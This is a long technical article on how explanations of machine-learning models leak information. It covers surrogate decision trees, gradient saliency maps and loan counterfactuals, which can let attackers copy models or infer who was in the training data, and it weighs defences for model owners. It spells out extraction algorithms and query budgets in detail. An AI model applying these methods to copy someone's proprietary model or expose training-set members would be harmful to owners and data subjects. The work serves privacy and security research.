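| Model under attack | Members flagged (of 700) | Non-members flagged (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult forest, no data | 252 (36%) | 75 (25%) |
| Its TREPAN tree | 539 (77%) | 143 (48%) |
| Ordinary Adult tree | 462 (66%) | 130 (43%) |
| Bank network, noisy data | 175 (25%) | 47 (16%) |
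| Its TREPAN tree | 504 (72%) | 271 (90%) |

An attack is informative only if it flags members more often than non-members. On Adult, the gap between these two rates grows from 11 points against the forest to 29 against its tree, so the tree seems to reveal more to this attack. On Bank, the attack on the tree flags 90% of non-members and only 72% of members, which is worse than guessing. The rise in recall from 0.25 to 0.72 would then mean only that the attack flags many more people. ALOA's results on Adult are also less worrying by this measure, with a gap of 27 points against the forest and 25 against its tree.

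If only half of the tested Bank records were members, the attack on the tree would flag 39% of non-members, and the leak would be real. But most of the records were probably members, because the attacks had a precision near 0.8 in REVEAL and seem too weak to reach that on an even split. When Naretto tested the same three attacks in her thesis with equal numbers of members and non-members, their accuracy against well-fitted Adult and Bank models, including ordinary decision trees, was between 47% and 53%, which is about chance.

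Small differences in REVEAL's results deserve little weight. One entry lists a precision of 0.10, a recall of 0.74 and an F1 score of 0.77, which is impossible because F1 is an average of precision and recall and cannot be higher than both.

### How faithful the trees were

The researchers' table of predictive performance is also puzzling because it seems to show some of the trees outperforming the models they imitate. The recall for each class implies that the Adult forest was right on about 82% of test records and its tree on about 99%. If both figures measured accuracy, the tree and the forest would disagree on at least 17% of the records, and the tree would be a poor imitation. It is also hard to see how a tree trained to imitate the forest could be right on so many records that the forest got wrong.

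More likely, the researchers scored the trees against the target's outputs. If so, the trees' figures measure fidelity, and publishing the Adult tree would reveal nearly all of the forest's decisions, leaving the owner little to keep secret.

Oksuz and colleagues write that membership leakage from global surrogates varies with fidelity and overfitting (fitting the training records so closely that the model does worse on new ones). REVEAL's results match the link with fidelity only loosely. Both falls in recall involve the tree that imitates the Synth network, which had some of the lowest scores in the performance table, but so does the largest rise, from 0.33 to 0.90.

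### Surrogates for a single decision

An owner can avoid publishing a global surrogate by explaining one decision at a time. Naretto and colleagues tested this with LORE, which generates records close to one input, labels them with the target model and fits a small decision tree to those labels. The tree provides a rule that explains the decision and others that show what would change it. On average, these local trees agreed with the target on about 97% of records.

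One local tree covers only a small part of the decision boundary, so the researchers attacked many of them and combined the most confident results by majority vote. The attack had lower recall against the local trees than against the target in 23 of 36 comparisons, based on the reported recalls because some of the published differences have the wrong sign. With no data, for example, MIA's recall on Bank fell from 0.65 against the forest to 0.12 against its local trees. This may be because LORE fits its trees to made-up records, whereas TREPAN also uses the training records.

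The number of explanations also affects how well the attack works. ALOA did poorly when the attacker had local trees for only 40 records, improved as the number grew, and levelled off at about 80. An owner can limit how many local explanations each person receives, but cannot control how many people pool their explanations.

Local surrogates are not always this safe. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) uses LIME's simple model of the target around one input to estimate the input's distance from the decision boundary. It then infers from that distance whether the input was in the training data. After calibration on about 30 records of known membership, the attack needed one query per person and had a success rate of 0.95 in the best case. Earlier work cited by Naretto and colleagues had found no membership risk from LIME, so the low figures for LORE may partly reflect the choice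 of attacks.

### What an owner can do before release

The owner knows who was in the training data, so it can attack its own tree and check how often the attacks are right. The test should include equal numbers of members and non-members, so that guessing scores 50%, and should run every attack on both the target and the tree. Average accuracy is not enough. If an attack recognises 1% of members with certainty and guesses about everyone else, its accuracy is barely above 50%, but it exposes 240 people in a training set of 24,000. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags no more than 1% of non-members.

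Other checks take less computation. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, Preen and Smith (2025) found that settings that make tree models risky on one dataset tend to make them risky on others. They used this finding to write simple rules that identify the riskiest settings before any training, and added a check on the structure of the finished model. They saw no correlation between accuracy and privacy risk, so an owner may be able to choose safer settings without making the tree less accurate.

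A smaller tree is an obvious precaution. A tree with 15 yes-or-no questions has 16 leaves, and every record in a leaf gets the same probabilities, so MIA cannot distinguish a member from a non-member in the same leaf. With 24,000 training records, the average leaf holds 1,500, while a large tree may have leaves with only one or two people in them. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (Ferry, 2023) compared greedy algorithms, which choose one question at a time, as TREPAN does, with algorithms that search for the best possible tree. At the same accuracy, the optimal trees were often more compact and leaked less about the training data. A smaller tree usually has lower fidelity, which protects the owner's secrets but makes the explanation less reliable for everyone else.

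The owner should also remove any counts of training records from the leaves. REVEAL's attacks use only the tree's answers, but a person with the file can also see the tree's structure. If a hospital's tree shows a count of one in the leaf for women over 90 with a certain blood type, a neighbour may recognise the patient. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes how Ferry and colleagues used this kind of information to reconstruct a random forest's training data exactly or almost exactly in some realistic cases. Releasing several models trained on the same data increases the risk, so an owner should be wary of publishing trees of different sizes for different readers.

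Avoiding overfitting in the target also helps. In Naretto's balanced tests on Synth, MIA was 88% accurate against a deliberately overfitted forest and 51% accurate against a well-fitted one. Allana and colleagues report that attacks also succeed more often on surrogates that imitate overfitted models.

Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee by adding randomness during training, so that including or leaving out any one person can change the result only slightly. Oksuz and colleagues point out that the guarantee extends to any explanation computed from the protected model alone. It does not cover a TREPAN tree, because the algorithm also uses the training records to choose its questions and generate new data. An owner who trained the target with differential privacy would have to protect the tree-building too, or build the tree from public records that the target has labelled.

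## Recovering an image classifier from gradient explanations

Owners of image classifiers usually offer a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the output. A decision tree would be a poor explanation, because a question such as "Is pixel 412 darker than 0.3?" means nothing to a reader. The simplest saliency map displays the input gradient, a gradient explanation with a number for each pixel.

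The map also contains information about the model. One gradient revealed all the invented lender's weights, and one would also reveal all the weights of an image classifier that computed a weighted sum of 784 pixels. Most image classifiers are neural networks, whose gradients differ from image to image, so a copier needs more than one. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) worked out how many gradients a copier needs for a small network.

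### A network made of linear pieces

Their network has *d* inputs and one layer of *h* hidden units. Each unit is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\, 0),$$

where the vector $A_i$ holds the weights of unit *i* and $w_i$ is the weight of that unit in the output. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is an ordinary weighted sum and its gradient stays constant. When unit *i* switches, the gradient jumps by exactly $w_i A_i$ or its negative.

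For example, a network with two inputs might output 3 max(x₁, 0) − 2 max(x₂, 0). Along the line from (−1, 3) to (3, −1), the gradient starts at (0, −2), becomes (3, −2) when x₁ turns positive, and becomes (3, 0) when x₂ turns negative. The gradient changes by (3, 0) and then by (0, 2), which are the weights of the two units up to sign.

The algorithm does the same with a network whose weights are unknown:

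1. Choose a random line through the space of inputs.
2. Find a stretch of the line whose two ends have different gradients. Keep halving it until the ends are so close together that probably only one unit switches between them, then subtract one gradient from the other.
3. Repeat until all *h* jumps are known.
4. Use ordinary outputs at 2*h* suitable points to set up equations that give the missing signs.

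The number of steps in each search grows only with the logarithm of *h*, so the total is of order *h* log *h* queries and does not depend on the number of inputs. A copier who sees only outputs needs on the order of *dh* queries. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, the network has 78,500 parameters. An output with its gradient supplies 785 numbers instead of one, so even a perfect method would need about 100 gradient queries. Milli and her co-authors also show that a copier without gradients can estimate each gradient by changing the inputs one at a time, which takes about 784 extra queries, so a gradient is worth roughly that many outputs.

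The proof requires the hidden units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others', so there can be no more hidden units than inputs. It also requires exact gradients, since rounding could hide a small jump. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to a network with one more layer.

### Copying by matching gradients

For networks used in practice, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained a copy to match both the target's class probabilities and its gradients, and compared it with a copy trained on the probabilities alone. The copier knew the target's architecture and had 10,000 unlabelled images from the same source as the training data.

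On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network (a standard design for images) reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, copying the same kind of network took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. Gradients helped less with the larger networks VGG11 and ResNet-18, reducing the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy about tenfold. They hardly helped when the copier guessed the architecture wrong and used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

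These comparisons count queries, which exaggerates the advantage of gradients because each gradient contains many more numbers than an ordinary output. Ten MNIST gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, and a thousand outputs with ten probabilities each contain 10,000. The copier learned from about as much data in both cases but needed far fewer requests with gradients. That difference matters to an owner who relies on a query limit or charges by the query.

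Gradients made the most difference when the copier had no real images. With random noise as input, the MNIST copy reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but only 71% after 10,000 queries without gradients. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 50% and 11%, and guessing would score 10%.

Later results are less consistent. *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations* (Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) compared six types of explanation using the same matching approach. On CIFAR-10, matching raw gradients cut the number of queries needed to come within 25 percentage points of the target's accuracy from 10,000 to about 1,600. On a set of Covid images, it made the copy worse. The researchers think this target was overfitted and was so confident about familiar images that its gradients were close to zero.

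They also report a strong correlation between the size of the explanation's values and the benefit to the copier, but their results only partly support this. On movement data from a fourth dataset, one type of map had an average squared value nearly three times that of any map on MNIST, yet it improved the copy only marginally.

### Copying without any images

A copier who wants to copy a model trained on rare data, such as medical scans, may have no similar images to send it. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) shows how gradients can help. Its method builds on data-free extraction, in which the copier trains the copy and a second network, called a generator, at the same time. The generator turns random numbers into images on which the copy and the target disagree, because the copy can learn most from those images.

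To improve the generator, the copier has to know how the disagreement *L* would change if each pixel changed. If *f* is the target and $\hat f$ the copy, and ℓ measures the difference between their outputs, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\,\nabla_x f(x) + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat f}\,\nabla_x \hat f(x).$$

The copier can compute everything here except $\nabla_x f(x)$, the target's input gradient. Without explanations, the copier estimates this gradient by nudging the image in a random direction and querying again. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so one nudge gives a very rough estimate. If the service returns raw gradients for every class, the copier gets the gradient exactly.

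Skipping the nudge saves only one query in seven, so most of the benefit comes from training the generator better. Oksuz and colleagues report figures from the 2024 version of the work, in which MEGEX reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries. The method without explanations needed 20 million queries to reach the same accuracy, and with that many MEGEX reached 91.61%.

The eightfold saving may overstate MEGEX's advantage. In the 2021 experiments, the MEGEX team's own run of the older method reached 80.6% after 20 million queries, but that method's original paper reported 88.1%. MEGEX passed 88.1% in fewer than 10 million queries, so compared with the original result it saved at least half the queries, though perhaps not seven-eighths. With a different formula for the disagreement, both methods ended at 72.1%, and they did equally well on the SVHN dataset of house-number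 photographs.

### What millions of queries mean in practice

*DisGUIDE* (2023), another paper on data-free extraction, estimates that 20 million queries could cost up to $100,000. Prices vary so widely between services that a general figure is nearly meaningless. Quan and colleagues assumed about 25 cents per query, 500 times Google's starting price in 2016.

| Price per query | 2.5 million queries | 20 million queries |
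|---|---|---|
| $0.0005 (Google in 2016) | $1,250 | $10,000 |
| $0.005 (*DisGUIDE*'s upper estimate) | $12,500 | $100,000 |
| $0.25 (Quan and colleagues) | $625,000 | $5,000,000 |

At ten queries a second, 2.5 million queries take about three days and 20 million take more than three weeks. A copier may also need more queries to replace failed runs. In a few of the 2021 runs, the copy learned nothing, and the researchers restarted any run that was still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries. The generated images look like abstract patterns, so an owner who inspected the queries would have a good chance of noticing them.

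*Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) argues that researchers have exaggerated how cost-effective copying a model is, partly because a sophisticated attack can take more expertise than training a model from scratch. This is convincing for CIFAR-10, since anyone can take pictures of everyday things like cats and lorries, but less so for a model trained on data that nobody else can get, which is the situation data-free extraction is meant for. The MEGEX experiments used public datasets, so they do not show how well data-free extraction would work in that situation.

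### Smoothed and integrated gradients

Commercial services tend to process gradients before showing them. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* lists two methods for image classifiers, integrated gradients and XRAI, and neither returns the raw gradient. Users have reason to prefer processed maps because a raw gradient can change sharply when the image barely changes.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several copies of an image, each with random noise added. Milli and colleagues found that it gave practically no protection against copying. On MNIST, they chose the noise level that gave the clearest maps, 1,000 times the standard deviation of the images, and the copier did about as well as with raw gradients.

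SmoothGrad interfered with MEGEX on CIFAR-10. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022), in a later paper also titled *MEGEX*, found that the copy's final accuracy was about 40% when the service averaged 1 or 10 gradients and about 60% when it averaged 25. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing pictures, smoothed gradients worked about as well as raw ones.

The two attacks probably differ because they use the map differently. A copier who matches explanations can smooth the copy's gradients in the same way before comparing them with the map, as Quan's team did. MEGEX treats the map as the exact slope at one image, but a smoothed map gives the average slope around that image. Averaging more gradients cancels some of the random error, so the extra smoothing that makes a map clearer for users can also make it more useful to a copier who matches explanations.

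The 40% accuracy also makes smoothing look more protective than it is. A copier who finds the maps misleading can ignore them and use the older method, which reached about 80% with the same 20 million queries. Smoothing can therefore remove, at most, the additional leakage from the maps.

Integrated gradients average the gradients along a path from a black image to the actual one, then multiply each pixel's average by its value. If the model is a weighted sum of the pixels, dividing by their values recovers the weights. For a neural network, Miura's team requested maps for the original image and a very slightly brighter one, then subtracted the first map from the second. The contributions from the path up to the original image cancel, which should leave the gradient at that image multiplied by the pixel values.

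The attack failed on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The researchers attribute this to the linear pieces of a deep network being too small for the method, but a coding error may be a simpler explanation. Their printed formula omits the division by the pixel values, and their brightness step was one part in 100 million, which the single-precision arithmetic common in deep learning would round away. If the code had either problem, we can conclude little about integrated gradients from the failure. Oksuz and colleagues report that integrated gradients were useful on Fashion-MNIST in the 2024 version, so a model's owner should not count on them as a defence.

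SVHN cannot settle the matter, because there every variant succeeded, even one that sent images from an untrained generator.

### Noise and coarser maps

An owner can also add noise to the map, but a little noise seems to give almost no protection. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues review, small perturbations of the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by 0.65 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on SVHN. Clipping, masking and noise have worked much better against membership inference, which is a different attack.

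More noise would make the model harder to copy, but it may hurt honest users first. If the noise is fresh each time, a copier can request the same map 100 times and average away nine-tenths of the noise, while a user who asks once gets all of it. The owner can prevent this by always returning the same noisy map for the same image, though a copier might still average out the noise by submitting slightly altered images.

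A coarser map, which shows the regions that mattered without giving a value for each pixel, has less detail than a gradient but can help someone copy the model as much or more. On the Covid images, Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, was the only explanation that clearly helped Quan and colleagues. With 2,000 queries, it reduced the gap between the copy's accuracy and the target's from 42 percentage points to 30.

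A copier can also make coarse maps without the owner's help. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) describes an attack that divides an image into regions, alters them and records how the target's output changes. If an image has 50 regions, this takes about 50 extra queries, compared with 3,072 to test every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image separately. If the owner withholds the map, the copier needs more queries to get the information, so a query limit has more effect.

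How much honest users lose by getting only a regional map depends on what they need to see. Google Cloud recommends XRAI, which ranks regions, for natural photographs, and integrated gradients for low-contrast images such as X-rays. A regional map should show that a classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of a scan, but it may be too coarse to show whether the classifier responded to a hairline fracture or to the bone around it.

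### Newer image models

There is little evidence about current image models. Oksuz and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026 and found little on systems that handle text. The image extraction studies they found mostly use small pictures and older networks. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) still tests its method on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and it does not use explanations. *Cutpurse* (2026) examines what explanations contribute to copying, but on tabular data.

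Research on newer models has focused on other attacks. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) manipulates the maps of CLIP, a model that links images and text, without changing its predictions. The paper describes the security of explanations for such models as largely unexplored.

Better generators may also make gradients less useful to a copier. *DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) starts from a diffusion model, which can already produce realistic images, to avoid the thousands of queries that a generator wastes while it learns from scratch. Much of MEGEX's advantage comes from training the generator faster. A copier who starts with a good generator should therefore gain less from the target's gradients, but nobody seems to have measured how much less.

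The best evidence from larger images comes from attempts to fool a classifier rather than copy it. Quan and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by searching for tiny changes that would make it misclassify a picture. Raw, smoothed and integrated gradients each reduced the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten. Gradients from a network of that size therefore still reveal a good deal about how it behaves near one image. Copying the network would require the same knowledge about every kind of image it handles.

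## Rebuilding a lending model from its advice to rejected applicants

A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected loan applicant what would have to change for approval, such as an income $10,000 higher, which is more useful to the applicant than a gradient. Lenders may like these explanations too, because they mention no weights or thresholds. But for the simplest lending models, a single counterfactual can contain the entire rule. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) reports that researchers disagreed about whether counterfactuals were safe. Some held that a counterfactual conveys a few facts about one applicant and nothing about the model's internal logic, which is wrong for these simple models.

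### What one piece of advice reveals

Good advice asks for as little change as possible, so researchers usually define the ideal counterfactual as the nearest input that gets the other decision. That point lies on the decision boundary. If it lay further inside the approved region, the applicant could stop slightly short of it and still get the loan, so it would not be the nearest. The advice therefore also reveals that the model rejects anyone who is closer to the applicant than the advised point is.

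Take the invented lender again, which approves a loan when 2 × income − 3 × debts + years employed is at least 4. An applicant with an income of 1, debts of 1 and one year of employment has a raw score of −4, so the advice has to add four points. Raising income alone would take two units ($20,000), and employment alone would take four more years. A combined change is shorter. Among all changes of the same length, the one that raises the score most is in proportion to the weights, so the nearest approved point is

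$$(1, 1, 1) + \frac{4}{2^2 + 3^2 + 1^2}\,(2, -3, 1) \approx (1.571,\ 0.143,\ 1.286).$$

| | Income | Debts | Years employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest approved point | 1.571 | 0.143 | 1.286 |
| Change | +0.571 | −0.857 | +0.286 |
| Change as a multiple of the change in years | 2 | −3 | 1 |

The applicant learns that getting the loan would take $5,714 more income, $8,571 less debt and about three and a half more months of work. Someone copying the model reads the weights off the last row, then puts the applicant's figures after these changes into the formula to get the threshold, 4.

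*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one exact counterfactual is enough to recover any linear rule, however many features it has, if the distance measure is smooth. The proof also covers logistic regression. With 100 features, Tramèr's equation-solving attack needs 101 scores, while this attack needs one counterfactual. Linear rules matter in practice because banks often face restrictions on using more complicated models, as Otto and colleagues point out.

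### Three letters instead of one

The one-answer attack assumes that the rule is linear, that the advice gives the exact nearest point, and that the copier knows the distance measure. It also assumes that every feature can take any value and that the lender is willing to suggest changing all of them. Real advice is likely to violate at least one of these assumptions, but if the rule is linear, the copier usually needs only a few more answers.

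Suppose the lender thinks a year of employment is twice as hard to change as $10,000 of income or debt, and measures distance accordingly. The nearest point then requires a smaller increase in employment, and the changes in income, debt and employment are in the ratio 2 to −3 to 0.25. A copier who assumed ordinary distance would underestimate the weight of employment by a factor of four.

Or suppose the lender adds up the sizes of the changes and minimises the total. The cheapest advice then usually changes only the feature with the largest weight, which here is debts. One such letter identifies the most important feature and a single point on the boundary. That is still useful, because several points on a flat boundary determine it, whatever the distance measure. These three applicants did not choose their figures to be informative:

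| Applicant | Income | Debts | Years employed | Debts at which the lender would approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |

A and B have worked for the same number of years, but A earns three more units and may carry two more units of debt, so three units of income offset two of debt. C may carry the same debt as B with one more unit of income and two fewer years of work, so one unit of income offsets two years of work. The weights on income, debt and years of work are therefore in the ratio 2 to −3 to 1. Substituting the figures from any of the three letters then gives the threshold.

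Otto and colleagues show that *p* + 1 chosen counterfactuals are enough for *p* features under this kind of distance. The copier learns from the extra one which way the advice points, which ensures that the remaining queries yield independent equations.

Leaving some features out of the advice has a similarly small effect. If the lender never advises anyone to stay longer in a job, the first applicant's letter reveals the ratio of the weights for income and debts, but not the weight for length of employment. A second letter, to someone with a different length of employment, reveals that weight. Otto and colleagues do not cover such restrictions, or features that come in categories, so their counts may not hold for a lender that uses occupation or postcode.

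An inexact answer hinders the copier more. The counterfactual in the earlier example, an income of 5 instead of 4, lies on the boundary but is not the nearest point, so it gives the copier one equation. If the lender had said 6 to be safe, the copier would have learned only that the boundary lies between 4 and 6.

### Curved boundaries

Even if the rule is not linear, the nearest point shows which way the boundary faces there. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the line from the applicant to the nearest point meets a smooth boundary at a right angle. Each answer therefore gives the copier a plane that touches the boundary at that point.

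With enough planes, the copier can enclose the approved region in a many-sided shape called a polytope. Dissanayake and Dutta use the theory of random polytopes to show how fast the enclosure tightens. With *n* counterfactuals and *d* features, the share of inputs on which copy and target disagree shrinks at least in proportion to

$$n^{-2/(d-1)}.$$

With three features, halving the disagreement takes twice as many counterfactuals. With 11 features it takes 32 times as many, and with 23 it takes 2,048 times as many. The result assumes that each counterfactual is the exact nearest approved point to the rejected applicant, and that the approved region is convex, meaning that anyone whose figures lie between those of two approved applicants would also get the loan. The formula probably overstates how many counterfactuals a copier needs, because the disagreement fell faster than this in the researchers'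 simulations.

A second result covers ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces. One counterfactual on each piece would be enough to reconstruct the boundary. If there are *k* pieces and the one hit least often is hit by a share *v* of random queries, the chance of missing at least one piece after *n* queries is at most *k*(1 − *v*)ⁿ. With 50 pieces and a *v* of 1%, about 690 queries bring that chance below 5%.

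### Training a copy on the advice

A copier who knows nothing about the shape of the boundary can train an ordinary surrogate instead. Each query gives the copier two labelled examples, the applicant with the lender's decision and the counterfactual with the opposite decision. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) were the first to test this, in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*. They targeted small neural networks and generated the counterfactuals with a tool called DiCE.

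On the Adult income data, fidelity depended on what the copier knew about the population:

| What the copier knows | Fidelity after 100 queries | Fidelity after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Has real records from the same source | 89% | 94–95% |
| Knows how each feature is distributed, but not how they combine | 86% | 93–94% |
| Knows only the permitted values | 82% | 84–86% |

Knowing the target's architecture made hardly any difference. With real records, 1,000 queries gave about 93% on the COMPAS data and 98% on a dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers.

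Aïvodji and colleagues compared these copies with one trained on 8,059 labels and no counterfactuals, which agreed with the Adult target only 81% of the time. They concluded that someone who knows nothing about the population can copy a model better with counterfactuals than a well-informed person can with eight times as many labels. This comparison seems unsound, because the labels-only copy's training most likely failed and it gave everyone the more common answer. It was right on 76.06% of the Adult test records, and roughly 76% of people in that data earn $50,000 or less. On the credit card data it was right on 77.86%, and about 78% of those customers did not default. It also scored exactly the same with two different architectures.

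If so, a copy that has learned nothing would have a fidelity of roughly 81%. The least informed copier's 82% after 100 queries is then almost worthless, and 85% after 1,000 is only a small improvement. The copies that reached 93% and 94% are still good, but the experiment does not show how much of that is due to the counterfactuals.

The experiments of Wang and colleagues are better evidence on that point. Averaged over 100 runs on each of five datasets, including two about borrowers, copies trained with counterfactuals agreed with the target more often than copies trained on labels alone. The gap narrowed as the number of queries grew. So for these small networks, the advice reduces the number of queries a copier needs, but a copier who makes more queries can do nearly as well without it.

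### Correcting the boundary shift

Training a surrogate on counterfactuals as if they were ordinary applicants puts its boundary in the wrong place. Among people with no debts and no employment history, the invented lender approves incomes of 2 and above. Someone with no income asks for advice, and the lender suggests an income of 2.1. A surrogate trained on a rejection at 0 and an approval at 2.1 tends to separate them in the middle, at about 1.05. It would approve everyone with an income between 1.05 and 2, all of whom the lender rejects. The error arises because the training treats both points alike, even though the counterfactual is close to the real boundary and the applicant is far from it.

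Wang and colleagues call this decision boundary shift. Their remedy, DualCF, sends the counterfactual back to the lender and asks for a counterfactual of that. The lender might reply that an income of 1.9 would lead to rejection. The copier trains on 2.1 and 1.9, whose midpoint is the true boundary, and discards the original applicant. One such pair is enough to copy a linear rule perfectly, even if the counterfactuals overshoot the boundary by an unknown amount, as long as the overshoot is equal on both sides.

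DualCF had the highest agreement on all five datasets when queries were few. However, it needs two pieces of advice for each starting applicant, and the researchers appear to have counted starting applicants rather than individual queries. If so, the reported counts understate how many queries DualCF needs.

The earlier method also needs a lender that will tell approved applicants what changes would get them rejected. Wang and colleagues admit that such a service is unusual, though it could warn a customer what to avoid. Dissanayake and Dutta therefore assume that only rejected applicants get advice. Their method, counterfactual clamping, changes how the surrogate learns from this advice. Ordinary training pushes the surrogate's probability of approval for any approved point, including a counterfactual, towards 1, which moves the boundary away from that point. Clamping penalises the surrogate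 only when it gives a counterfactual a probability below 0.5, the value at the boundary. It allows higher probabilities because some counterfactuals lie further inside the approved region.

After 400 queries, clamping gave higher fidelity on all four datasets, whether the researchers measured it on realistic people or on inputs drawn evenly from everything the target accepts:

| Data | Realistic people: ordinary training | Realistic people: clamping | Evenly drawn inputs: ordinary training | Evenly drawn inputs: clamping |
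|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Credit card default | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Home equity loans (HELOC) | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

The advice that a considerate lender would give anyway, to rejected applicants only, was therefore enough for a good copy of these networks.

### Exact copies of trees and forests

Decision trees need a different approach because their boundaries have corners, but each part of the boundary is a threshold on one feature, which a copier can exploit. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) does this with an algorithm that queries for the nearest change of decision within a chosen region.

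A second, hypothetical lender approves anyone with an income of at least 3 and debts of at most 2, where both can range from 0 to 10.

1. The copier asks about the centre of the whole space, income 5 and debts 5. The lender rejects this applicant, and the nearest approved point has debts of 2. The copier splits the space there.
2. In the part with debts above 2, the copier asks about the new centre, and the lender replies that nobody in this part would get the loan. The copier labels the whole part "rejected".
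3. In the part with debts of 2 or less, the centre has income 5 and debts 1, and the lender approves. The nearest rejection is just below an income of 3, so the copier splits there.
4. One request for each of the two remaining parts confirms that the decision never changes inside them.

Five requests are enough to copy the model exactly and prove that the copy is exact. Training a surrogate on examples does not prove this, because the surrogate may have missed a small region. The request-based procedure also works on a random forest, since the combined vote of many trees still divides the space into rectangular blocks.

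On COMPAS data, Khouna and colleagues needed an average of 74 queries to copy forests of five trees exactly, and 148 for forests of 50 trees with more than 9,000 nodes in total. Surrogates trained on counterfactuals, including DualCF's, reached 98% to 100% fidelity on test data with 3,000 queries.

These forests were easier to copy than their size suggests. The data had only five features, three yes-or-no and two whole-number, so thousands of nodes must repeat the same few thresholds. In the worst case, the number of requests grows with the product of the number of thresholds on each feature. With ten thresholds on each of five features, the attack could take 322,101 requests. A tree with many continuous features may therefore be safe from this attack, even if every request gets an answer.

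### Which of these answers a lender would give

| Attack | What the copier needs | Would a lender provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Otto and colleagues | Exact nearest points for made-up applicants | Possibly, through an online calculator |
| Aïvodji and colleagues | Advice for approved and rejected applicants | Only for the rejected |
| Wang and colleagues | Advice on how an approved applicant could lose the loan | Probably not |
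| Dissanayake and Dutta | A point near the boundary for each rejected applicant | Yes, if it gives numerical advice at all |
| Khouna and colleagues | The nearest change in either direction, inside any chosen region, or confirmation that there is none | Not in full |

All of these attacks depend on numerical advice. If a lender tells a rejected applicant that their debts are too high but not how much lower they should be, the copier does not get a point on the boundary, and the applicant does not know whether to repay $1,000 or $10,000.

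Exact nearest points are easy to calculate for a linear rule but hard for a forest. Khouna and colleagues used a specialised optimisation program to find exact points, while many practical tools return one that is only reasonably close. Such a point may also be poor advice. In one example from Aïvodji and colleagues, a 33-year-old with an associate's degree would be classified as a high earner if they had a doctorate and $33,703 in capital gains and worked one hour less a week.

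Choosing a region would be useful to applicants as well as to copiers. Someone whose salary is fixed for the next year may want to know what would get them approved without a rise. A tool that lets people set limits on what they can change provides half of the answers the tree attack needs. The lender can still withhold the other half by never explaining how to turn an approval into a rejection.

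### Giving less advice, or less exact advice

Advising only rejected applicants is the restriction with the smallest drawback. It blocks DualCF and the tree attack as they were designed, and successful applicants miss only a warning about what might lose them the loan. It does not protect a linear rule, because a copier can always invent an applicant whom the lender is sure to reject.

The lender can also offer one counterfactual instead of several. Aïvodji and colleagues found that fidelity rose when each query returned three, five or seven alternatives. But a single suggestion can be less useful to the applicant, who may be told only to earn more when they could have paid off a debt instead.

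Making the advice less exact has disappointing results. Dissanayake and Dutta tried several kinds of counterfactual on the home equity data, with 200 queries and clamping:

| Kind of advice | Fidelity on realistic people |
|---|---|
| Nearest point | 96% |
| Few features changed | 96% |
| Some features held fixed | 95% |
| Figures of a real accepted applicant | 96% |
| Safety margin added | 95% |
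| Realistic profile generated by a neural network | 82% |

Only the last kind made copying noticeably harder. Every kind except the first often landed further inside the approved region, so applicants would have to change more than the loan requires. Using a real accepted applicant is the worst trade-off because it reveals one customer's financial details to another and barely hinders copying. Khouna and colleagues found that ordinary surrogates usually learned more from DiCE's approximate counterfactuals than from exact ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied.

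Lenders have a good reason to build a safety margin into their advice, since an applicant who meets the threshold exactly can lose the loan when a payslip turns out $50 lower than expected. Otto and colleagues show that for linear rules, a copier who knows the margin must also learn the decision for each applicant, and they count this as extra protection. This adds no protection here, because a rejection letter already contains the decision. An unknown margin hides the threshold but not the weights, and a copier who can also get yes-or-no decisions will soon find the threshold.

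Rounding has a similar effect. If the invented lender rounded its advice to A, B and C down to a multiple of $5,000 of debt, the letters would give limits of 2, 0 and 0, and each applicant would repay $3,333 more than necessary. Because the rounding happens to lower each limit by the same amount, the copier would still find the right weights but would put the threshold at 5 instead of 4. If the rounding lowered the limits by different amounts, the weights would be slightly wrong too, but more letters would help average out the errors.

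### Private counterfactuals

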